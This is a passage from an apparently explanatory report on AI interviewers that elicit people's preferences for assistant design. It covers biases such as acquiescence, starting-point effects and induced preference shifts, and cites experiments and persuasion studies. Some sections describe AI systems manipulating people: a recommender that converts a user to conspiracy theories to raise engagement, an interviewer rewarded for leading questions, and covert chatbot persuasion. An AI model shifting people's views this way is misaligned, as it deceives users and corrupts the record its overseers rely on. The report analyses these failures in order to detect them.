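A yes-or-no question always proposes something, so neutral wording can't remove all of the distortion. The designer can ask a randomly chosen half of the group the opposite question. Suppose 70% of one half say yes when asked whether the assistant should keep quiet about a colleague's drinking, and 45% of the other half say yes when asked whether it should tell someone. These figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. If the excess comes from people who would say yes to either version, those people make up 15% of the group. Excluding them from the first half leaves 55 yes answers out of 85, so about 65% of the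 others want the assistant to keep quiet.

This corrects the group result but doesn't show which individuals said yes out of habit. To check one person, the interviewer has to ask about a second case in which someone with the same view would answer no.

### Possibilities the interviewer never considers

Suppose an interviewer assumes that people who dislike an assistant's memory feature object to how long it stores their details. It asks the woman with the shared tablet whether a month is too long. She says yes, and adds that a week is also too long and a day would be better. Her answers are honest, because a shorter period gives her husband less time to see the diagnosis. But the interviewer records that she wants the assistant to delete health details after a day, so she will have to explain her condition again every morning.

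Asking an open question before any specific ones would help, and so would regularly offering "something else" as an answer. But an interviewer can also misread an open answer to fit its assumptions, so a stronger check is to add a second interviewer with different assumptions. Running the second interviewer on a different language model will often change the questions, as De Lima and Yang's tests suggest, but the designer should also change the starting hypotheses. For example, one interviewer could begin with storage time and the other with who might see the screen.

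The designer can then randomly assign people to the two interviewers. If one interviewer's profiles are mostly about storage and the other's are mostly about visibility, the interviewers are probably responsible, since the two groups should be similar. Held-out choices can show which profiles are more accurate. Agreement between the profiles is less informative, because both interviewers may have overlooked the same thing.

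### How early answers steer later questions

An interviewer can distort a result by choosing whom to ask again, even if every question is neutral. Suppose half the employees of a large company want the assistant to tell someone when a colleague admits to drinking at lunch, and half want it to keep quiet. People sometimes misread the question or respond carelessly, so each answer has only an 80% chance of matching the person's real view.

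The interviewer first asks everyone about one case. If someone chooses to keep quiet, it asks them about a second, nearly identical case, because keeping quiet could be dangerous. It records each person's latest answer as their view, so only people who first chose to keep quiet get a chance to change their recorded answer.

| Answers | Share of people | View recorded | Chance they really want it to tell someone |
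|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell someone** | 50% | Tell someone | 80% |
| **Keep quiet, then tell someone** | 16% | Tell someone | 50% |
| **Keep quiet both times** | 34% | Keep quiet | 6% |

The interviewer records 66% of employees as wanting the assistant to tell someone, although the true figure is 50%, because it gives people a chance to correct a mistaken answer only if they said "keep quiet". The simplest remedy is to follow up both answers equally often.

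Hauser and Toubia (2005) analysed a related problem in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. Adaptive conjoint programs often ask people to compare two products they seem to like equally, judging by their earlier answers. Errors in those answers therefore affect which questions the program asks. A major feature and a minor one will seem closest in value when errors have made the minor one look too valuable or the major one not valuable enough. Ordinary estimation methods don't account for this and leave the small part-worths (the estimated values of features) too high relative to the large ones, so a manufacturer might spend too much on a feature that buyers hardly care about. In the data Hauser and Toubia examined, the bias was about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers.

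### When Bayesian analysis solves the problem

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule, and averaging it over everyone gives the correct result: 0.50 × 80% + 0.16 × 50% + 0.34 × 6% = 50%. The analysis needs no correction for the interviewer's choice of whom to ask again. To see why, write $\theta$ for the person's real view, $q_t$ for question number $t$ and $y_t$ for the answer. The probability of each possible view after the interview is

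$$P(\theta\mid \text{interview})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_t P(y_t\mid q_t,\theta)\;P(q_t\mid \text{earlier questions and answers})$$

The final term is the chance that the interviewer would ask that question. It depends on what the person has already said but not on her real view, so it is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels out.

This works only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the questions. Dropping the first "keep quiet" and analysing only the second answer would bring back the bias. The term also doesn't cancel if the interviewer reacts to something missing from the record, such as a hesitant tone of voice.

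The analysis also needs an accurate model of how people answer. Suppose the program is set to treat each answer as 95% reliable when the true figure is 80%. It will then treat a single "tell someone" as near-certain and estimate that 56% of employees want the assistant to tell someone. If the interviewer had asked everyone just once, the same mistake would have done no harm in this example, because the errors in the two directions would have cancelled. Wang and colleagues also attribute their adaptive questions falling behind a fixed set to a wrong model of people.

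People may also change their answer when they hear nearly the same question twice, thinking the interviewer disliked the first one. A program that treats the second answer as an independent measurement will then give that answer too much weight.

### Prices that depend on the first offer

Sequential price questions have a similar weakness. An interviewer asks whether someone would pay $20 a month for an assistant that keeps her data on her own device. It raises the price if she says yes and lowers it if she says no. The final price often depends on the starting price, because people take the first price as a hint about what is reasonable. Economists call this starting-point bias.

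A simple way to represent it is to treat the recorded amount as a mixture of the person's real limit $w$ and the starting price $b$:

$$\text{recorded amount}=(1-\gamma)\,w+\gamma\, b$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the starting price pulls answers toward it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If people would really pay $40 on average and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the average answer is $34 when the interview starts at $20 and $52 when it starts at $80. A Bayesian program without this effect in its model will estimate the true average wrongly in both cases, and asking more questions will only reduce the uncertainty it reports.

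Researchers can detect the problem by assigning the starting price at random. In this example, a $60 difference in starting price produced an $18 difference in the result, so $\gamma$ is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.3. The average limit is then ($34 − 0.3 × $20) ÷ 0.7 = $40. This calculation assumes that the starting price affects everyone in the same simple way, and it can't recover any particular person's limit. Asking people to name a price before mentioning one avoids the hint, although many find that difficult.

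### What the summary leaves out

Even after a good conversation, the interviewer can misstate the person's view in its summary. It might record Martin's rule as "the assistant should report dangerous behaviour" and leave out his condition that the driver first get a chance to hand over the keys. Everything in that summary came from Martin, but an assistant that followed it would report drivers without giving them that chance, which he opposes.

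An interviewer can also record a more specific answer than the person gave. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI interviewer by phone on members of an American survey panel. In the first round of calls, if a person answered "liberal" when the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the AI would record "somewhat liberal" without checking. If this happened often, the survey would undercount very liberal people, and nobody reading the data could tell. The researchers changed the system to ask for clarification when more than one option might fit. They also warn that uncaught speech recognition errors can get into the data.

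Yun and colleagues propose linking every inference to the messages behind it, which would help people catch unsupported claims but wouldn't reveal omissions. To find those, a second model can list every condition and exception the person mentioned in the transcript and flag any missing from the summary. The interviewer can then ask the person whether each one matters.

### Agreeing with a wrong summary

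Reading the summary back should catch many of these errors, but people tend to agree with what an interviewer proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing is quick and polite, and a summary that is nearly right can be hard to fault.

Suppose an interviewer summarises 1,000 people's preferences and gets 70% right. People accept 95% of the correct summaries and 60% of the wrong ones.

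| | Summaries | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| **Wrong** | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 845 | 155 |

Of the 845 accepted summaries, 665 are right, or about 79%. Keeping only the summaries that people accept raises accuracy only from 70% to 79%. The acceptance rate of 84.5% is higher than both figures, so a company that reported it as accuracy would overstate how often its summaries are right.

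A better interviewer would reduce the problem even if people were just as likely to agree with its summaries. If 90% of its summaries were right, 93% of the ones people accepted would be right. The share of wrong summaries that people accept is the hardest of these numbers to guess, and the best evidence on it comes from an experiment by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

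### The NORC experiment

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that ask follow-up questions and sort people's answers into categories during a survey. A later version appeared in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026. The researchers recruited about 1,800 American adults from an online panel in July 2024, with quotas for age, gender and education, and randomly divided them into three equal groups.

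All three groups answered questions about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, their main news source and their job. The standard group took an ordinary survey with fixed options and text boxes. The other two groups typed their answers to a chatbot.

In the follow-up group, the chatbot could ask for more detail or a more relevant answer, but only once per question. In the confirmation group, it assigned the answer to a category, such as immigration, and asked whether that was correct. If the person said no, or if the chatbot couldn't find a category, it showed the whole list of categories. The researchers gave the chatbot the category names but no example answers for them.

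The follow-ups led people to give more specific answers and explain their opinions more often than people in the standard group did, according to human coders who didn't know which group an answer came from. The coders found no significant difference in relevance, completeness, clarity or repetition.

Other participants had also used most of the extra words. Barari and colleagues compared each answer's vocabulary with that of all the answers to the same question, and found that answers after a follow-up were no more distinctive than answers without one. The follow-ups may therefore have drawn out more detail about familiar ideas rather than new ideas. Vocabulary is only a rough measure of whether an idea is new, since a person can express an unusual view in ordinary words.

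The chatbot also followed up on 96% to 99% of answers, depending on the question, so a fixed request for more detail after every answer might have done nearly as well. The experiment had no group that received such a request.

The average conversation lasted six minutes in the follow-up group, compared with three in the standard group. Follow-ups also worsened ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had quit gave no ratings, so the true effect was probably larger. Confirmation questions had no detectable effect on the ratings.

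The evidence on quitting is less clear. In one passage, the 2025 paper reports that 88 people quit in the confirmation group and 43 in the standard group. But its statistical analysis shows no increase in quitting from confirmation questions, and a 2 to 3 percentage point increase from follow-ups that appears only on the first question. The groups may be swapped in one of these passages.

### How often people accepted the wrong category

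The researchers checked the chatbot's categories by counting how often people in the confirmation group accepted them and by having three human coders categorise a sample of 100 answers to each question.

| Question | Respondents accepted the chatbot's category | Most coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most important national problem** | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| **Whether the economy is good or bad** | 96.2% | 90.9% |
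| **Reasons for that view** | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| **Main news source** | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| **Job** | 91.8% | 77.9% |

On average, respondents accepted 95% of the categories and the coders agreed with 75%. If the coders were right, a quarter of the categories were wrong, and respondents must have accepted about 78% of those to reach 95% overall, even if they accepted every correct one. The 60% in the earlier example may therefore be optimistic. For the reasons behind people's views of the economy, the same calculation gives 89%, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from a yes.

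However, the coders weren't always right, because they saw only the text, while respondents knew what they had meant. Someone who typed an unusual abbreviation for a television channel would recognise the right category, but a coder might not. The gap was largest for news sources, where Barari and colleagues say names and abbreviations caused trouble. The 78% is therefore a sign of a serious problem, but not a reliable measure of its size.

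The clearest sign of acquiescence is that respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. But some of this gap may come from respondents who wrote a vague answer, had a specific problem in mind, and found it on the list.

The errors also tended to be small. People who rejected a category often chose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. Categories that were common in the confirmation group were generally common in the other groups too. A researcher who wants to know which problems worry Americans most could probably accept such errors, but a designer building an assistant for one person can't, because another person's opposite error won't improve that assistant.

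The chatbot was a version of GPT-3 adapted for market research. Current models would probably categorise answers more accurately, so people would see fewer wrong categories, but that wouldn't make them more willing to reject the wrong ones.

### Offering rival summaries

An interviewer can reduce automatic agreement by offering at least two summaries. For Joanna, one might be "The assistant should protect everyone's privacy" and the other "The assistant should keep secrets from managers who could use them against someone". She can't accept both just to be polite. The summaries should be about the same length and sound equally admirable, and the interviewer should randomise their order.

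Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list in which the chatbot's category is the default or suggested choice. A default could also attract people who want to finish quickly, so an unmarked list seems safer, though the experiment tested neither kind of list. The researchers also propose giving everyone fixed options plus "other", and having the chatbot categorise and confirm only the answers people type under "other".

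Offering people rival summaries doesn't help if both are wrong and people are reluctant to choose "neither". The interviewer should therefore also test the summaries on a case where they imply different answers, as it did with Martin's principles.

A company can also measure how readily its users approve wrong summaries. It could show a random sample of people a summary with one important point reversed, record how many accept it, and tell them about the change immediately afterwards. If people accept 60% of wrong summaries and 95% of right ones, and the overall acceptance rate is 84.5%, the share of summaries that are right is

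$$\frac{0.845-0.60}{0.95-0.60}=0.70$$

This recovers the true accuracy from the earlier example. The acceptance rate for correct summaries must still be measured, for example among people who have carefully rewritten their own summaries. The errors in the altered summaries must also be about as hard to spot as the interviewer's real mistakes, or the estimate will be too high or too low. Hall and colleagues' participants often missed even a complete reversal of their own answers, so a company shouldn't assume that its users will do much better.

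### Who or what is asking

People also adjust their answers to the person or system asking. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey has interviewed workers since 1986, traditionally face to face. In its latest round, researchers also gave the questionnaire to a separate online panel. Face to face, 14% said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online, according to a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor quoted in Guillaud's *Qui pose la question ?* (2026). The face-to-face figure was 17% in 2012, so a researcher who switched to the online questionnaire in 2024 could have reported a rise in dissatisfaction when the face-to-face results showed a fall.

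In *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) compared the 2,824 face-to-face interviews with 1,892 responses from the panel, a few of which came by phone. Before the survey, they had identified questions that people might answer too positively in front of an interviewer. On 81% of these, the panel gave less positive answers, and on 63% the difference was statistically significant. On 10%, the panel's answers were statistically significantly more positive.

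The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two methods, so the two groups of respondents may have differed. Adjusting for age, education, occupation and other characteristics made little difference overall, but people who join a survey panel may differ in ways nobody measured. Nearly half of the questions for which the researchers had predicted no effect also showed notable differences. Most face-to-face respondents completed two parts of the questionnaire themselves on a computer, yet their answers to many of those questions still differed from the panel's. Butt and colleagues suggest that having an interviewer in the room may have been enough to influence them, but differences between the two groups could also explain it.

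It isn't obvious whether people treat an AI interviewer more like a person or more like a form. Nesta, a British innovation agency, has run small trials of AI interviewers. Guillaud reports that people who distrusted AI tended to give short answers, while others found the AI less judgemental and easier to talk to than a person face to face. People who could use their first language instead of English said much more than in face-to-face interviews. In the early trials, some participants asked ChatGPT for the "right" answers. An AI interviewer may therefore get franker answers from some people and shorter ones from others, which would distort any comparison between the two groups.

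People have more reason to adjust their answers when something depends on the result. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study which found that AI interviews change how job candidates behave and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate. Martin faces a milder version of this if his employer runs the interview. He may suspect that his manager will read the transcript, and so say that the assistant should report a colleague's drinking. If only an outside researcher will see his answers, telling him so could help. The researcher can also describe the interviewer differently to randomly chosen groups, or give some groups a plain form instead, and see whether the answers differ.

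### Speaking and typing

The same AI interviewer can also produce different records depending on whether people speak or type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or could do either. Those who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed, but their answers received only 28% more thematic codes.

A designer who counts themes could conclude that someone who spoke has more complex preferences than someone who typed, when they differed only in how they answered. Word counts would mislead even more. Letting people choose how to answer makes the problem worse, because those who choose to speak may already be more talkative. A researcher who wants to compare people should have them all answer the same way, or assign them at random to speak or type and compare people only within each group.

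Making everyone speak would produce the longest answers, but not necessarily the most honest ones. Participants in all three groups of Valli's study reported being about equally willing to open up, yet 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy. The woman with the shared tablet might not mention her diagnosis aloud while her husband is in the next room, and the interviewer could easily record that she has no concerns about health information. Letting her type her answers to sensitive questions would be worth it, even if they were somewhat shorter.

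## When the interview changes what the person wants

An interviewer can ask fair questions and summarise the answers accurately, yet still record a preference that the person didn't have when the interview started. Suppose Joanna has never thought about whether the office assistant should remind people to take breaks. If someone asked her, she would say yes. The interviewer instead asks how the assistant should decide who needs a break, and she realises that it would have to track when everyone is typing. By the end, she opposes the reminders. This change is an induced shift, and a designer who reads the record could wrongly assume that colleagues who haven't had that conversation also oppose the reminders.

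### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists believe that people often have no preference on a question until somebody asks it. The classic evidence is from experiments Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $80. Many people chose the safer bet, but put a higher price on the riskier one when the researchers asked for the lowest amount they would sell each bet for.

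Someone with a settled ranking of two bets wouldn't choose one and then put a higher price on the other. The usual explanation for why people do this is that choosing makes them think about their chance of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the size of the prize. Slovic later argued that people construct many of their preferences this way, using whatever method the question brings to mind.

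This is a problem for Li and colleagues' formula, which has nothing to compare a model with if the person hasn't formed a judgement yet. Still, people do have some settled preferences. The woman with the shared tablet knew before any interview that she didn't want her husband to see her diagnosis, but she may never have considered whether the assistant could mention it through her headphones while he is in the room.

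People are probably most likely to form a preference on the spot when a case is unfamiliar or involves a trade-off they haven't faced. An adaptive interviewer tends to pick such cases because it can't predict the answers. It may therefore spend much of its time on the preferences it could most easily influence.

If the person had no earlier view, the interview can't have replaced one. But another interviewer might have led her to a different view, and that possibility matters just as much to a designer who has to act on the result.

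### The answer before or after reflection

Researchers disagree about whether the answer someone gives before or after thinking a question through is the better record of what they want.

One argument for using the earlier answer is that people usually act without being interviewed first. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. They often vote, shop and tap buttons in the same way. A company that wants to know how the public will react to break reminders therefore needs the answer Joanna would have given at the start. Her later answer also depends partly on which considerations the interviewer happened to raise.

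The argument for the later answer starts from the same observation. An answer that depends on what comes to mind may change tomorrow, so it is a poor basis for a rule that an assistant will follow for years. The philosopher Robert Goodin uses the phrase "deliberation within" for weighing the arguments privately before taking a position. On this view, Joanna's opposition to the reminders represents her better than a quick yes, because she now knows what they involve.

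Fixed surveys don't purely record people's earlier views either. Wuttke and colleagues point out that the answer options can suggest ideas to people, and cite a 1986 study in which people gave opinions on issues that didn't exist.

A rule that always favoured a person's earlier preferences, or always their later ones, would go wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant always follows her first instruction, she can never revise it. But if its developers train it to maximise her later satisfaction, it may learn to ease her worries about her health so that she enjoys the fast food without guilt.

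The choice therefore depends on what the answer is for and why it changed. An assistant set up for Joanna should usually follow her considered view, but a forecast of public behavior should not rely on it. Joanna changed her mind because she noticed something about how the reminders would work, which she can check. If she had changed it only because the interviewer kept bringing up surveillance, the designer would have less reason to trust her new answer.

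### An experiment on immigration and tariffs

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) measured how an AI interview changes people's answers. This is the experiment with 2,243 American adults that Ohio State University summarised, and the figures below come from the June 2025 draft. The researchers asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally "if certain requirements are met", and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. They randomly assigned people to five groups.

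| Group | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed only** | Answered on a seven-point scale | – |
| **Fixed, then "why"** | Answered on a seven-point scale | Answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| **Fixed, then AI** | Answered on a seven-point scale | Talked to an AI interviewer |
| **AI, then fixed** | Talked to an AI interviewer | Answered on a seven-point scale |
| **AI only** | Talked to an AI interviewer | – |

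The researchers told the interviewer to ask at most three follow-ups on each issue and avoid leading questions. At the end of the survey, after questions about personality and politics, participants answered the two seven-point questions again.

The interviews drew out an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than the fixed "why" question did. The median time was under 7 minutes for people who answered only fixed questions and 14.5 minutes for those who started with the AI. Everyone received $3, so the second group earned about half as much per hour, but the interviews had little or no effect on satisfaction. The platform was free for researchers, but Austin and colleagues estimate that the language model would otherwise have cost about $0.008 per interview.

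People who talked to the AI first were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). That is about 0.18 standard deviations, the unit researchers use to compare effects measured on different scales. There was no such effect on views about tariffs.

It is unclear what caused the change. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found the interviewer pushing back against people's views in only about 5% of interviews, and the researchers think even that figure is too high. But they had also told the interviewer to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which may have led some to reconsider. People who started with the AI, unlike the other groups, also saw a sentence telling them that they had now thought the issue through and asking them to summarise their thoughts.

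The interview may also have made people notice the words "if certain requirements are met", a condition the tariff question didn't have. Nearly half of the supporters who talked to the AI after answering mentioned the lack of a criminal record. Someone who reads the question quickly may picture everybody being allowed to stay, but after several minutes on it may picture only people who meet the requirements. In that case, the interview would have changed how people understood the question more than what they wanted.

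The researchers also studied people who answered first and explained afterwards. They counted how many gave a different answer at the end of the survey, and measured extremity by how far answers had moved away from the middle of the scale. The table shows the differences from the group that answered only fixed questions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | After a fixed "why" question | After an AI interview |
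|---|---|---|
| **Changed answer, immigration** | +6 percentage points (2 to 11) | +13 percentage points (9 to 18) |
| **Changed answer, tariffs** | +3 percentage points (−1 to 7) | +8 percentage points (4 to 11) |
| **Extremity, immigration** | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| **Extremity, tariffs** | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.020 to 0.090) |

The increases in extremity are small. An increase of 0.064 would result if 64 more people in every 1,000 moved one step towards an end of the scale.

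The fixed "why" question had similar but less certain effects. On immigration, it led to nearly half as many extra changes of answer as the AI interview and almost as large an increase in extremity. Part of the effect may therefore come from having to give reasons. The rest could come from adapting the questions or from asking more of them, since the "why" group answered only one. A group asked several fixed follow-ups would have helped separate these explanations.

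Giving a rating first also affected what people said in the interview. Supporters of tariffs who had already given a rating talked more about domestic production, while those who started with the AI interview talked more about protecting jobs. The interview and the fixed question may each influence the other, depending on which comes first. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews about migration may have affected the survey answers that followed, and recommend randomising the order in future.

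### Rewarding an interviewer for changing people's minds

A developer could accidentally train an interviewer to shift people's opinions by rewarding it for predicting what they say after the interview. Austin and colleagues' interviewer was not trained to shift opinions.

Suppose people are evenly split between options A and B. If the interviewer asks a neutral question, it can correctly predict 70% of people's later answers. If it asks a leading question, 80% of people choose A afterwards, whatever they thought before. The interviewer can then predict A for everyone and be right 80% of the time without learning anything about what people wanted before the interview.

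Guessing the most common answer also scores 80%, so comparing this interviewer with a majority baseline reveals the problem. The comparison wouldn't reveal it if the interviewer tossed a coin to decide whether to push each person towards A or B.

| Interviewer | Later answers it predicts | Majority baseline | Earlier views it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks a neutral question** | 70% | 50% | 70% |
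| **Pushes everyone towards A** | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| **Pushes each person towards A or B at random** | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The third interviewer beats the baseline by 30 percentage points, more than the neutral one does, but predicts people's earlier views no better than a coin toss. The table assumes that the neutral question changes nobody's mind. Only the last column shows this failure, and an evaluator needs answers from before the interview to fill it in.

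An interview can change what a person wants without anyone intending it. For example, STaR-GATE trained a model on its own highest-scoring conversations. If a developer did the same with real people and scored each conversation by how well it predicted their later answers, the training could favour leading questions. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns more generally that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

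Recommender systems have a similar incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because there is more content for them. A system that maximises long-term engagement therefore benefits from moving people towards those tastes.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. After three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system aims to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, its best strategy is to convert him.

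### Remedies and their limits

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences would protect Bob only if he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and he would never get a chance to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In an interview, the same standard would penalise the question that helped Joanna realise what the reminders involved.

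Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper instead proposes penalising only changes that differ from ones the designer considers safe. It measures the difference as

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item the person chose at time $t$, $u_t$ represents their preferences at that time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences they would have had after a safe change. Multiplying $x_t$ by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. If a person now values an article at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.4 after a safe change, the article adds 0.5 to $D$.

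The researchers suggest treating a change in preferences as safe if it would also have happened with randomly chosen recommendations. In their simulations, recommenders that kept $D$ low avoided manipulating users while still keeping them engaged. But real people's preferences may change in ways that a model trained on their past choices can't predict.

The designer of an interviewer could use the changes that occur in people who haven't been interviewed as the baseline. The penalty would then discourage leading questions, but also the question about how the assistant should decide who needs a break, because both move people away from the answers they would otherwise have given. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises some harmless changes, because no list of safe ones can be complete.

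The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. All of them either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead only partly reduces the undesirable influence. It would probably help even less in an interview, because the system benefits from a leading question as soon as the person answers the next one.

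A developer can avoid much of the problem by scoring the interviewer on answers that it can't change, such as the old survey answers in VISTA's evaluation. But recorded answers exist only for questions someone has already asked, so an interviewer can't learn to improvise from them. The developer could also survey people a few weeks before the interview and score the interviewer on how well it predicts those answers. The interviewer would then lose points for predicting Joanna's considered view instead of her first reaction, so this method works best for preferences that people already hold firmly.

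### What deliberate persuasion can achieve

Persuasion experiments suggest how far a conversation with an AI can move people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy issues through typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved people by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. It was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

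Much of that advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. Its conversations averaged about 37 checkable factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, the number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

An interviewer that only asks questions makes few claims, and persuasion relies mainly on claims. But it may need to explain something before asking, such as how an assistant stores health details. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor at telling when their partner gave them false information. A designer should therefore check the interviewer's explanations as carefully as its questions, including whether they mention only the advantages of an option.

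Persuasion had much less effect when it was hidden in everyday chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a change barely distinguishable from zero and equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

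The covert effect isn't a good guide to how much an interview would change what people want. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people whose chatbot was told to argue about it, and when it did, the chatbot usually mentioned it only briefly. In an interview about basic income, everyone would discuss it at length.

In a smaller, more comparable experiment from the same study, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a positive picture and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. Austin and colleagues' interviewer moved opinions on immigration by about the same amount, 0.18, without instructions to favour either side. The topics and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but an interview can evidently shift opinions as much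 as some deliberate persuasion does.

A persuader also tries to move people in a direction chosen beforehand, so its success shows up as a change in the average answer. An interviewer that just makes people think may move some towards A and others towards B, leaving the average unchanged even though many people have changed their minds. An evaluator therefore also needs to check how many people changed their answers and whether opinions became more extreme.

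### How to detect an induced shift

Comparing one person's answers before and after an interview isn't enough to show that the interview changed what they want, because people also change their answers for other reasons. Suppose 10% of people would change their answer without an interview and 23% do so after one, a gap as large as the one Austin and colleagues found on immigration. Of every 23 people who change their answer after an interview, about 10 would probably have done so anyway, and you couldn't tell from the transcripts which ones.

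To measure the interview's effect on the whole group, an evaluator can randomly assign people to an interview or no interview, then ask everyone the same neutral question. People should answer this question themselves, because an error in the interviewer's summary could be mistaken for a change in preferences caused by the interview.

Suppose 50% of the people without an interview support break reminders, compared with 55% of those who had one. To have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, the evaluator needs about this many people in each group:

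$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages written as decimals, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Detecting a larger shift takes far fewer people.

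| Support without an interview | Support after an interview | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 71% | 81 |

The last row is for a shift of 21 percentage points, as large as the one from Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation. A pilot with 100 people in each group would probably detect an interviewer that persuasive but usually miss one that moved people by 5 points.

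At the prices Deng and colleagues paid, 1,560 AI-led interviews would cost about $52,000. An evaluator who already has people's answers from a survey several weeks earlier needs fewer interviews. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the required number to roughly 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the original, or about 560 per group.

A company that already plans to interview thousands of people can run the test at almost no extra cost. It asks a random half of them the neutral question just before the interview and the other half just after, then compares their answers. But answering the question first may affect what people say in the interview, as it did with tariffs.

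Randomly assigning people to two different interviewers can reveal recording errors, and it can also help find the cause of a shift in what people want. One interviewer might ask how the assistant should decide who needs a break, while the other asks what would help colleagues take breaks. The evaluator then compares the two groups' answers to the same neutral question. The evaluator still needs the group that wasn't interviewed, because both interviewers may have pushed people in the same direction.

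The evaluator should also ask everyone again later, including the people who had no interview, because news and other events can change opinions too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If an interview's effect fades as quickly, a designer who writes Joanna's answer into the assistant's permanent settings may be following a view she held for only a few weeks.

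A lasting shift isn't necessarily a good one. Bob would pass a retest for as long as the system kept showing him conspiracy theories, because he would still say he wanted them. So the evaluator also has to ask people why they changed their minds, and check whether what the interviewer told them was true and whether it left out anything that might have changed their minds back.

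## Combining many interviews into a result about a group

A designer can learn from one interview that Joanna opposes break reminders because the office assistant would have to track her typing. Before he drops the feature for everybody, he needs to know how many of her colleagues share her objection. He will probably start by counting how many people mention being monitored, unless he wants to rank values by how wise people find them, as in the moral graph. But an adaptive interviewer asks different people different questions, so some people who don't mention monitoring may never have been asked anything that would bring it to mind.

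### What a count of mentions measures

Suppose 60% of the employees at a large company worry about monitoring, and the interviewer asks a random half of the workforce about it. Of the people who worry, 90% say so when the interviewer asks, and 20% bring it up when it doesn't. The concern then appears in this share of interviews:

$$0.60\times(0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2)=0.33$$

A report that 33% of employees worry about monitoring would leave out nearly half of those who do. It could also rank concerns in the wrong order. If 40% worry about wrong answers and the interviewer asks everyone about those, 36% will mention them, and wrong answers will look like a more common worry than monitoring.

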